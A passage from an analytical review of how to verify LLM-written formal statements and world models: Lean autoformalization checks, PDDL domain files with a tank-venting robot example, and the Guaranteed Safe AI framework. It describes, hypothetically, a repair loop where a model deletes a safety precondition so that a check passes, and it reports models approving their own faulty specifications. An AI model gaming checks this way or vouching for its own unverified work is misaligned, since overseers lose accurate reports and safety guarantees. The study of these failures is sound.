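Another approach needs neither a reference answer nor a judge. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, applied it to 150 Texas traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules. It has four steps:

1. A model translates the rule into a logical formula.
2. In a fresh call, the model translates the formula back into English, without seeing the rule.
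3. In another fresh call, it translates that English into a second formula.
4. Z3 checks whether any situation would make one formula true and the other false.

If Z3 finds no case where the formulas differ, they are equivalent and the rule passes. Otherwise, a model reads all four texts, identifies the first translation that went wrong and explains the error. The system repairs that step, redoes the later ones and checks again, up to three times.

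Z3's verdict in the last step is sound, but it answers a narrower question than whether the formula is faithful. Let y be the first formula, B the translation back into English and F the translation into logic. The check asks whether

y is equivalent to F(B(y)).

The final comparison does not include the original rule. Suppose a rule forbids drivers from passing a stopped school bus unless a police officer waves them on, and the first translation into logic drops the exception. The second step correctly puts that formula back into words as "no driver may pass a stopped school bus," and the third correctly translates those words into logic. Both formulas lack the exception, so they match and the rule passes the check.

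Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that an omission can pass the check undetected. They describe it as an error that affects both translations in the same way, but a single misreading is enough if the later steps are accurate. If those steps were perfect, every formula would pass, however wrong. The check can expose an error in the first translation only by accident, for instance if the model infers the missing exception from the names in the formula and restores it. It can also reject a faithful formula because of an error in a later step.

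The round-trip check may still be somewhat informative, because a confusing rule is likely to cause trouble at every step. To test this, Amrollahi and colleagues used a small language model to compare each original rule with its English back-translation. After repair, the model flagged an apparent change of meaning about twice as often in rules that failed the round trip as in rules that passed. It also flagged about 16% of the rules that passed, though the model is unreliable on legal text.

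The human evidence is thin. One of the researchers, who did not know the verdicts, read the formulas for 25 rules and judged that 13 of the 14 that passed were faithful, as were 8 of the 11 that failed, so most of the failures were false rejections. The difference between three unfaithful formulas among the failures and one among the passes could easily be chance. All four were wrong only in a detail, such as a bound or a qualifier.

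In the main runs, the same model did all the translating, diagnosing and repairing. When GPT-5.2 filled every role, it blamed the first translation in 83% of diagnoses on the traffic rules and 97% on the wildlife rules. Replacing it with Claude Opus 4.6 for the diagnosis alone raised the number of passing traffic rules from 124 to 136 of 150. This gain is weak evidence for using a different model as the checker, because the prompt explains most of the problem. GPT-5.2 had been told to examine the steps in order and stop at the first fault, and without that instruction it blamed the first translation for only 9% of the traffic rules. More passes also do not mean more faithful formulas, since repairing a later step can produce a match without changing the first formula.

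### Reading, calculating and looking for empty proofs

Mei and Douglas also translate statements back into English, but they compare the result with the source. They developed their checks while putting the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions into Lean. The library is a reference work with 8,833 numbered formulas from NIST, the US standards agency. Their method has three parts, and a statement can't pass automatically if any of them flags a problem.

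In the first part, models read the Lean statement in two ways. GPT-5.5 compares it directly with the source. Separately, Gemini 3.1 Pro translates the Lean into English, with the comments removed so that it can't copy the author's intended meaning from them. GPT-5.5 then compares this translation with the source. GPT-5.5 also receives a list of conditions stated earlier in the chapter.

In the second part, a program converts the Lean statement into a numerical test, picks points where the formula should hold and computes both sides. This works only for statements that a computer can evaluate. The test can miss a condition that is wrong at a few isolated points or one that is too narrow, because the formula still holds at every point the program tests.

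The third part, the vacuity check, looks for vacuous statements, which are provable only because they are trivial or their assumptions contradict each other. The check tries simple proof methods that should not be enough for a substantial theorem. If a finished proof exists, the program also replaces the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder. The first section's example of a number that is both even and odd shows why this works:

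```
theorem seven (n : Nat)
    (even : n % 2 = 0) (odd : n % 2 = 1) : n = 7 := by
  omega

theorem anything (Q : Prop) (n : Nat)
    (even : n % 2 = 0) (odd : n % 2 = 1) : Q := by
  omega
```

The first theorem concludes that n is 7, and the second concludes an arbitrary proposition Q. The same one-word proof works for both, so the proof never depended on the conclusion, and the assumptions are almost certainly contradictory.

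Mei and Douglas compared the combined method with several alternatives on statements with known labels. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each judged the statements by reading them directly. LeanScorer has a model judge a statement piece by piece. The special-functions set comes from the NIST project, and the ProofNet labels come from *Ground False*. The counts of accepted correct statements are calculated from the published figures.

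| Checker | Special functions: correct accepted (of 182) | Wrong accepted (of 289) | Accepted that are wrong | ProofNet: correct accepted (of 163) | Wrong accepted (of 204) | Accepted that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined method | 100 | 5 | 4.8% | 139 | 14 | 9.2% |
| LeanScorer | 83 | 10 | 10.8% | 118 | 17 | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 150 | 28 | 15.7% | 150 | 26 | 14.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 160 | 72 | 31.0% | 162 | 44 | 21.4% |

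The combined method let through the fewest wrong statements on both sets, but it flagged 45.1% of the correct special-functions statements. When the two models judged 16 statements per call to save money, a larger share of the statements they accepted was wrong, 22.2% for GPT-5.5 and 35.2% for Opus.

A smaller share of the accepted statements would be wrong in a project where most statements are already correct. If 90% of the statements were correct and each checker's acceptance rates stayed the same, about 3% of the statements Opus accepted would be wrong, compared with 1.3% for GPT-5.5 and 0.3% for the combined method.

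The special-functions set favors the combined method. Of the 289 wrong statements, 160 are deliberate alterations. Another 76 are past errors that the project's own numerical or vacuity check had found, so those two checks have an advantage. The ProofNet comparison is fairer because a separate group judged those statements and no model graded its own work. The combined method still did best there, but by a smaller margin.

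The numerical check's flags were the most reliable. It flagged 85 ProofNet statements, all of which the audit had labelled wrong, and 76 statements in the *Beyond Compilation* set, with no false alarms. The GPT-5.2 judge had accepted 41 of those 76. On the research projects, four of the check's 12 flags were false alarms because the program had matched a Lean definition with the wrong numerical function.

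The model judges were less consistent. The special-functions set includes 40 statements that had already passed the reading check, along with copies that differ only in variable names and so have the same meaning. This time, the back-translation check flagged nine of the originals and 12 of the copies, although only two in each group were wrong.

Agents can correct simple faults and resubmit a statement, but only a human expert can approve one that has failed the checks, for example because the source contains a misprint. This review is slower than proving. The project has complete proofs of 1,142 statements and verified the meaning of 641, so the meaning of at least 501 proved statements is still unverified. In the chapter on hypergeometric functions, 157 statements have proofs and 52 have been verified.

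### Contradictory assumptions about the Fresnel zeros

One of the project's early errors concerned the Fresnel integral C(z), the integral of cos(πt²/2) from 0 to z. The NIST library orders the zeros of C with positive real and imaginary parts by increasing absolute value. It gives formulas for their positions far along the list, where the real parts grow without limit and the imaginary parts shrink towards zero.

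The Lean version assumed a sequence of complex numbers with four properties:

- every member is a zero of C
- every member lies in the first quadrant
- the sequence contains every zero in that quadrant
- the real parts strictly increase

The last property should have mentioned absolute values. As written, no sequence has all four properties, even though the absolute value and the real part are nearly the same far along the list. If x + iy is a zero of C, then so is its mirror image across the diagonal, y + ix. Zeros with a large x and a tiny y therefore have mirror images with a tiny real part, and the sequence has to include these too. Since the real parts increase, the first member must have the smallest real part, but some mirror image always has a smaller one.

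The theorem was provable because its assumptions contradict each other, so the kernel correctly accepted its proof. The vacuity check rejected the statement, but every other method in the comparison, including both reading checks, classified it as faithful.

That last fact is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a review of the proof had already exposed the contradiction, and Mei and Douglas built the vacuity check in response. Model judges can also catch contradictions that are easier to see. Of 20 statements deliberately given impossible assumptions, GPT-5.5 flagged all 20 and Opus flagged 19. The contradiction in the Fresnel case was harder to see because finding it required a fact about the symmetry of C that the statement doesn't mention.

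The vacuity check needs a finished proof, and it detects contradictory assumptions only if the proof exploits the contradiction. If the proof reaches the conclusion by an ordinary route, it fails once the placeholder is in place, and the check misses the contradiction. The check's simpler tests also raise many false alarms, because some true statements have short proofs. Ten of the check's 23 alarms on the *Beyond Compilation* set were false.

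Changing "real part" to "absolute value" would not fully repair the theorem either. A zero and its mirror image have the same absolute value, and the formulas fit only the one near the real axis. A reader who knows the subject understands which zeros the library refers to, but a formal version has to specify them.

### A faithful translation of a false claim

The opposite problem appears in the *Beyond Compilation* set. The English statement concerns a function f that is smooth in the complex sense on a region containing the unit disk, with f(0) not equal to zero. It claims that there is one constant C such that, for every m and every z in the disk,

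|1 − (a₀ + a₁z + … + aₘzᵐ)| ≤ C|z|ᵐ⁺¹,

where aₖ is the k-th Taylor coefficient of f divided by f(0). The Lean version says exactly the same.

The numerical check used f(z) = eᶻ with m = 1. The sum is then 1 + z, so the left side is |z|, and the claim becomes |z| ≤ C|z|². For z = 0.001 this requires C to be at least 1,000, and smaller z requires a larger C, so no constant works and the claim is false. GPT-5.5, Opus and the other judges all passed the statement, and none of their explanations mentioned the problem.

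They were right by their instructions, because the translation is faithful to the text, but it probably doesn't match what the text's author meant. Replacing the 1 on the left with f(z)/f(0) makes the claim true and turns it into a standard bound on the error of a Taylor approximation. A false statement like this one does limited harm when someone tries to prove it, since the kernel will never accept a proof, but it is more dangerous as an assumption in another theorem.

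The same kind of calculation found misprints in the NIST library itself. One formula set an infinite sum equal to the function θ₄. At a test point, the sum was 1.5982 and θ₄ was 0.3972, but the related function θ₂ matched the sum to 25 decimal places. The library's committee confirmed and corrected this misprint and two others.

### Two answers to a question that has one

*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies another fault that a program can confirm. If a mathematics problem has exactly one answer, but Lean accepts proofs of two different answers under the same formal statement, that statement must be wrong.

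In one example, some children share 12 candies, each child gets 4, and the question is how many children there are. The formal version left out the 4 and required only that the answer divide 12. Lean then accepted a proof that the answer is 3 and another that it is 6. Proofs of two different answers always justify rejecting a formal statement, as long as the original problem has a single answer. Finding only one provable answer is little evidence that the statement is right, because a wrong statement may also have only one, or the prover may fail to find the second.

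On 626 competition and textbook problems, the test flagged 1.8% of the statements that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote. It flagged 5.4% of all statements from three smaller, openly available formalizers, or about one in nine of those for which any answer could be proved. Lin and colleagues gave 225 flagged statements to Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, which agreed that 187 were unfaithful and 17 were faithful. Both models changed their minds about all 17 when they were told that two answers had passed and asked to explain why, so they could recognize the faults once they knew where to look.

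### When the text leaves the meaning open

Finding every defect in a formal statement is harder than noticing that it has one. Feng and colleagues had four experts mark, phrase by phrase, how 460 Lean statements correspond to their English sources. Of these, 296 had at least one defect. Eight models then did the same task with all the relevant context.

GPT-6 Astra, the best of the tested models at locating defects, judged whether whole statements were faithful with 93.1% accuracy, averaged over faithful and unfaithful ones. But it found every defect in only 34.3% of the defective statements, and in 4.5% of those with two or more defects. Most of the defects it missed were in passages it had not matched with anything in the other text. So a generator that fixed every defect Astra listed would often still have a wrong statement. The models did especially badly when the defect depended on something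 outside the sentence, such as the textbook's convention about the letter F.

Feng and colleagues also removed the surrounding context from 146 items. For 85 of them, the Lean version was faithful under one reading of the remaining text and unfaithful under another, so the correct response was that the question could not be decided. Astra gave this response 28.2% of the time, and no other model did better. It called 46.3% of these items unfaithful and 25.5% faithful.

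When the context specified which reading applied, Astra judged both versions of an item correctly in 96.9% of cases. For 52 of the 85 items, it judged both versions correctly but still gave a definite verdict in all three attempts when the context was missing. Those verdicts relied on Astra's own assumption about which reading applied. Without the context, only someone who knows which reading the author intended can say whether that assumption is correct.

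## What follows when one system builds and checks a world model?

A wrong world model can cause physical harm because people and machines act on plans derived from it, whereas a wrong theorem statement mostly wastes its users' time. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), a prominent safety proposal, would nevertheless base its guarantees on world models. It describes a family of approaches with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects the outside world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

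Call a world model adequate if it leaves out and misstates nothing that bears on the specification. Let ε be the highest probability of harm that the proof allows if the model is adequate, and δ the probability that the model is inadequate. The overall probability of harm is then at most

ε + δ.

A verifier might reduce ε to one in a million, but if δ is 5%, the limit stays at about 5%. Only evidence about the world model can lower δ.

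Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help build these models, and they rank the ways to get one by how much assurance each gives. At a middle level, machine learning produces a model of causes and effects, and developers test its predictions on situations and interventions that were not in the training data. At a higher level, AI may help write explicit causal models, but human experts audit them in full. The proposal therefore doesn't rely on an AI's approval of its own model. But a full audit is slow, and a developer in a hurry might let the AI that built the model check it too.

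### A missing precondition

Suppose an engineer gives a model this description of a maintenance robot: "The robot can vent a tank, open its hatch and inspect the inside. It must vent the tank before inspecting it." The model writes three PDDL actions:

```
(:action vent
  :parameters (?t)
  :precondition (pressurized ?t)
  :effect (and (not (pressurized ?t)) (vented ?t)))

(:action open-hatch
  :parameters (?t)
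  :precondition (hatch-closed ?t)
  :effect (and (not (hatch-closed ?t)) (hatch-open ?t)))

(:action inspect
  :parameters (?t)
  :precondition (and (hatch-open ?t) (vented ?t))
  :effect (inspected ?t))
```

The engineer considers opening the hatch part of inspecting the tank. The model treats the two as separate actions, as the first sentence suggests, and applies the venting rule only to the inspection, so `open-hatch` lacks the precondition that the tank is vented.

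At the start, the tank is under pressure and its hatch is closed. A planner can solve the problem by opening the hatch, venting the tank and then inspecting it. VAL accepts the plan because the hatch is closed before the first step, the tank is pressurized before the second, and the hatch is open and the tank vented before the third. In the real plant, the first step would release the full pressure at anyone standing nearby.

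The error entered when the model translated the second sentence. Every later check makes a comparison that the error doesn't affect:

| Check | What it compares | Why the error passes |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | The file with the rules of PDDL | PDDL does not prescribe which preconditions an action needs |
| Planner | The goal with what the actions can achieve | Removing a precondition never makes a solvable problem unsolvable |
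| VAL | The plan with the domain file | Every precondition in the file holds |
| A model with the same misreading | The domain file with the description | It also takes "inspecting" to exclude opening the hatch |

Test runs might not reveal the error either. Venting the tank first also gives a valid three-step plan, and if the planner returns that one, the error won't show.

The guarantee is no better if the same model also writes the safety specification. The model might specify that the robot never inspects a pressurized tank, and a verifier could correctly prove this for every plan the file allows. If the engineer separately specified that no pressurized tank ever has an open hatch, the verifier would find a violation after the first step. A specification from another source can therefore expose a missing precondition, provided the domain file includes the relevant facts. If the model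 had left pressure out of the file, the engineer could not state this rule in the file's terms.

### Valid games with a different structure

*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tests how often a world model that runs correctly also has the intended structure. Its 44 scenarios comprise 10 toy environments, 9 games with known rules, 11 open-ended situations such as decisions about scarce resources, and 14 cases in which local norms may matter. The language models had to describe each scenario as a partially observable stochastic game, in which one or more players may each see only part of the current state and chance can affect the results of their actions.

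Hand-written world models of the toy environments were used to test the scoring method. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote the world models for the other scenarios. The main results cover 410 first attempts.

Djaffal and colleagues checked them at three levels:

- A mechanical audit tests whether the model runs and is consistent, for example whether the probabilities of each action's outcomes add up to one.
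- A structural comparison measures agreement with a reference. In the game track, it first matches up players, states and actions, so that different names don't matter, and then follows both games for up to three moves. Coverage is the share of the reference's structure that the generated model reproduces, and precision is the share of the generated structure that the reference supports. The score, called F1, combines the two and is 1 for a perfect match.
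- A semantic checklist, which a program applies, looks for elements that should be present and for unsupported assumptions.

| Track | World models | Passed the audit | Passed the checklist | Mean structural agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 135 | 134 | 135 | 0.366 |
| Situations | 135 | 104 | 105 | 0.432 |
| Cultural cases | 140 | 125 | 133 | 0.553 |

(The summary in the paper gives 136 for the last checklist figure, but its detailed counts add up to 133. The agreement scores are not comparable across tracks, because only the games had a complete reference model.)

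In the game track, nearly every model passed the audit and all passed the checklist, but only 28 of the 134 valid ones matched the reference exactly. In one game, the reference has two bid levels and the scoring rubric rules out invented bid amounts. Claude Opus 5 wrote a 101-state version with bids of 0, 1, 2 and 3. It passed both the audit and the checklist but scored 0.04 on structural agreement. The extra bids change which strategies the players can use to coordinate, so a planner could solve this version correctly and still give bad advice about the real game.

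In the games, the language models wrongly added structure more often than they left it out, and coverage exceeded precision for all of them. In the open-ended situations, four of the five mostly left structure out. Only one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 11 situational models gave any player a choice between actions, whereas all 11 of Claude's did. A model without such choices can't help anyone compare decisions.

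The score of 0.366 does not measure how much of each model was wrong, because a situation may have several reasonable formalizations and the scoring also penalizes extra detail. One of the hand-written toy models scored only 0.68 because it branched more finely than its reference. A looser comparison, which looks at collections of structural features instead of matching whole games, gives the same 135 game models an average of about 0.72.

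Agreement varied more between games than between models, with average scores from 0.095 to 0.634. Djaffal and colleagues suggest that when all five models diverge from the reference, the game probably allows several reasonable formalizations. The models could also have misread the game in the same way. The game results can't separate these explanations because the scores measure each model's agreement with the reference, not with the other models.

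Djaffal and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning for the games, so the results may understate what the models can do. They have specified a procedure for human review but have not yet carried it out. They also did not test how the differences would affect a planner's decisions.

In the cultural track, only the country named in the description varied. In a case about an anonymous complaint against a manager, Llama's model for India let the robot go from evidence to punishment in two steps, while its model for a Native American setting in the United States had a chain of 16 states. Across the track, naming the country barely changed the checklist scores but lowered structural agreement for four of the five language models. This is weak evidence of an effect, because each condition had only one sample and identical prompts often gave different results in the game track, where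 only 4 of 45 combinations of language model and game matched the reference in all three runs.

### What a repair loop can detect

A repair loop stops once the file passes its checks, so it can fix only the kinds of error that those checks detect.

Cui, Scotti and Mirandola (2026), in *CVE2AP*, had models turn descriptions of known software vulnerabilities into PDDL descriptions of attacks. When a planner reported a syntax error or an unsolvable problem, the model could retry up to three times. This raised the share of files with correct syntax by up to 49 percentage points and the share with a solution by up to 41. Similarity in meaning to the vulnerability description or to an expert's version, measured with text embeddings, fell slightly. A language-model judge approved 93.1% of GPT-5.5's files, but only 78.6% had a solution, so at least 14.5% of the files must have been approved despite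 containing no workable attack.

Solvability feedback is useful when a file omits something the plan needs. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a delivery problem omits the connection between two locations. No truck can make the trip, the planner fails, and the model restores the missing fact. In the tank example, by contrast, the missing precondition makes the problem easier to solve. A solvability loop might even introduce this error. If a file correctly required venting before the hatch could open but omitted the vent action's effect, the planner would find no plan. The model could then add the effect or delete the safety precondition, and either change would end the loop.

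This weakness can affect the evaluation as well as the repair. *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model looks for inconsistencies in each action, and planners are then run on one problem. The system stops as soon as any planner finds a plan. With the finished domains, planners solved 95% of the test problems when the system used DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 93% when it used GPT-5-mini. But a domain with too few preconditions can score perfectly on that measure. In Miconic, an elevator domain, the DeepSeek version had only 93% of the preconditions in the reference, yet planners using it solved every test problem. The missing preconditions may have been harmless, but the solving rate did not reveal that they were missing. The precondition coverage figures do not count preconditions that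 the model wrongly added.

A model can also check its world model with tests it writes itself. In Ye, Xiao and colleagues' *UniDomain* (2025), a model builds domains from videos of robot arms and writes five test problems for each. It writes them from the task and the list of possible facts, without access to the actions, so it can't tailor the tests to faulty actions. A planner must solve at least three of the five. Another language model then checks whether the plan for the hardest solved problem violates common sense, such as by stacking an object on itself.

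The plan reader could catch errors the planner misses. Ye and colleagues found that without it, the domains were solvable but lacked essential task logic. However, this experiment counted a domain as successful if it passed the system's own checks. A test on 100 new tasks gives better evidence because human experts made the final judgement. The full system succeeded on 85% of them. People also operated the robot, so this figure measures the plans and not the robot's skill.

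Even a combination of all these checks leaves errors. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to write, repair and criticize problem files for a given domain. A file passed only if its syntax was correct, it fitted the domain, VAL accepted a plan for it and the critic approved it. Files that passed often did not match the benchmark's reference, especially in problems involving time and quantities. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 showed the same pattern, although some of the mismatches may be harmless.

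Observed behavior adds information that the description lacks. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) includes a prompt that gives a model its PDDL files and the trajectory of a plan, with an instruction to modify the files. Successful runs can expose an overly strict precondition or a missing effect, but a missing precondition shows up only if the observed behavior includes a failed action or a plan that someone has marked as unacceptable.

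Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026), in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, used both kinds of record. They compared language models with a sound repair program on 12 domains in which earlier researchers had randomly added or removed preconditions and effects. The program satisfied every test but scored only 0.49 for agreement with the true corrections. It chooses the smallest repair that satisfies the tests and doesn't use the meanings of names. The tests therefore left much of the correct repair undetermined. The best language model, GLM 5.2, reached 0.87 for agreement without seeing the tests, but its repairs satisfied only 82% of them. With the tests in the prompt, the best pass rate was 92%, from DeepSeek V4 Pro. The two approaches could be combined by having a language model propose repairs and a program reject any that fail a test.

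### What the builder's approval is worth

None of these studies measured how often a builder falsely accepts its own world models, so the evidence comes partly from related tasks. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, GPT-5.3-Codex approved about a quarter of its own wrong specifications. Models reviewing medical images were much more likely to accept their own errors than comparable errors by other models. All of this evidence concerns unintended errors, not faults that a builder deliberately hides.

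A review by the builder is still worth having. It takes little extra work, and a capable builder may do better than a weaker outsider. But it catches some kinds of error much more reliably than others. Suppose that, of 100 domain files, 20 contain a slip, such as a forgotten effect, and 10 contain a misreading of the description. If the builder approves all 70 correct files and catches 90% of the slips but only 10% of the misreadings, it approves 81 files, of which 2 contain slips and 9 contain misreadings. The share of faulty files falls from 30% to 14%. Another review by the same model would catch most of the remaining slips but probably few of the misreadings.

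These figures are invented, but they show how approval could mislead someone relying on a safety proof. If 14% of approved models were inadequate, δ would be 0.14, however small the proof made ε. VAL and the verifier take the domain file as given, so their approvals would add no evidence about the misreading. Only the builder would have judged whether the file describes the world.

The builder's review can therefore decide which drafts to discard or send back for repair, but it should not be the final acceptance. The builder can also list the choices it made, which is more useful than a verdict. For example, the engineer can immediately correct "I assumed that the robot may open the hatch before venting the tank."

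### Better procedures, better models and models too large to read

Gemini's step-by-step plan checks showed that explicit procedures for self-checking can work, but tracing a plan through a domain file can't reveal errors in the file itself. A procedure that matches each sentence of the description with a precondition would also miss the error in the tank file, because the venting rule does appear there, under `inspect`.

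A better procedure would check what could go wrong if the robot took each action in each possible state. A capable model would probably identify opening a pressurized tank as dangerous. Language models have this advantage over VAL, and the plan reader in UniDomain uses it. It works best for familiar hazards. If the danger comes from a local fact, such as a gauge that reads zero when broken, the model can identify the danger only if somebody has recorded that fact.

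Models are also improving quickly. In the repair tests by Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher, GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 0.38 for agreement with the true corrections, and GLM 5.2, from two years later, scored 0.87. Better models will make fewer slips and misreadings, so δ will fall. But a developer stating a value for δ must measure it against something other than the builder's own assessment. Some gaps remain however capable the model is. For example, GPT-6 Astra usually gave a definite verdict on Lean statements even when the context needed to judge them was missing. A better model might ask for that context more often, but someone would still have to supply it.

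The most serious reply is that people cannot read very large models. UniDomain's full collection of domains contains 3,137 actions, and a world model for a power grid or a hospital could be far larger. If a reviewer reads 300 randomly chosen actions and finds no fault, the true fault rate is probably below about 1% (with 95% confidence), but 31 actions in the UniDomain collection could still be faulty. Sampling actions also can't reveal missing actions or facts. To find those, the reviewer has to choose known hazards, or sentences from the description, and check whether the model represents them.

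This reply shows that people need help, but not that the builder's approval can replace them. People don't have to read everything with equal care. For their 100 test tasks, Ye and colleagues reduced the collection to a domain with 61 actions, which a person could read. Programs can also search a large model for plans that violate a specification, so that people only have to judge the results.

### Remedies and the errors they catch

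Other checks help to the extent that they add information the builder lacked or did not use. The table shows four of them applied to the tank and the invented bids.

| Remedy | Missing venting rule | Invented bids | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying real observations | Caught if the records include an attempt to open a pressurized tank that failed or did harm | Caught only if someone tried an invented bid | Rare events and actions nobody tried |
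| Comparing independent formalizations | Caught if one of them puts the rule on `open-hatch` | Caught if one of them keeps to two levels | Errors that all of them share |
| Review by another model family | Caught if that model reads "inspecting" more broadly or notices the danger | Caught if it compares the bids with the rules | Shared misreadings and unstated intentions |
| Human review | Caught if the engineer sees the action or the plan | Caught if the author of the game sees the list of bids | Details in a large model |

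Replaying observations is the only one of the four that compares the world model directly with the world, so it can correct a mistake that every person and every model made. It is good at finding wrong effects, but safety rules are harder because many of them forbid things that are physically possible. For example, the robot can open the hatch of a pressurized tank, and a carefully run plant will have no record of anyone doing so. An engineer can fill the gap by writing down forbidden plans, but these are human judgements rather than observations.

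Two builders could independently formalize the same description, each writing a domain file. If both use the same names for actions and facts, a planner can generate plans from each file and VAL can check them against the other. With a correct tank file, VAL would reject the plan that opens the hatch first. The check has to run in both directions, because every plan from the stricter file would also pass under the looser one. This differs from the round-trip check on legal rules, where the second formula came from the first and could repeat its omissions.

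Such comparisons could produce too many differences to review, since even repeated runs of one model rarely produced the same game. Developers could start with differences that affect the safety specification, such as a plan that one file allows but that leads to a forbidden state in the other. A difference doesn't show which file is right, and agreement is weaker evidence of correctness when the builders tend to make the same errors. Using different model families makes shared errors less likely, but the work on correlated errors shows that it doesn't rule them out.

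Human review is the only remedy that can settle what the engineer meant, though people also make mistakes. Xie and colleagues found errors in specifications that experts had reviewed. Reviewers are likely to do better with a concrete case than with a long file. If two formalizations of the tank disagree about whether the robot may open the hatch while the tank is under pressure, the engineer can answer that question without reading either of them.
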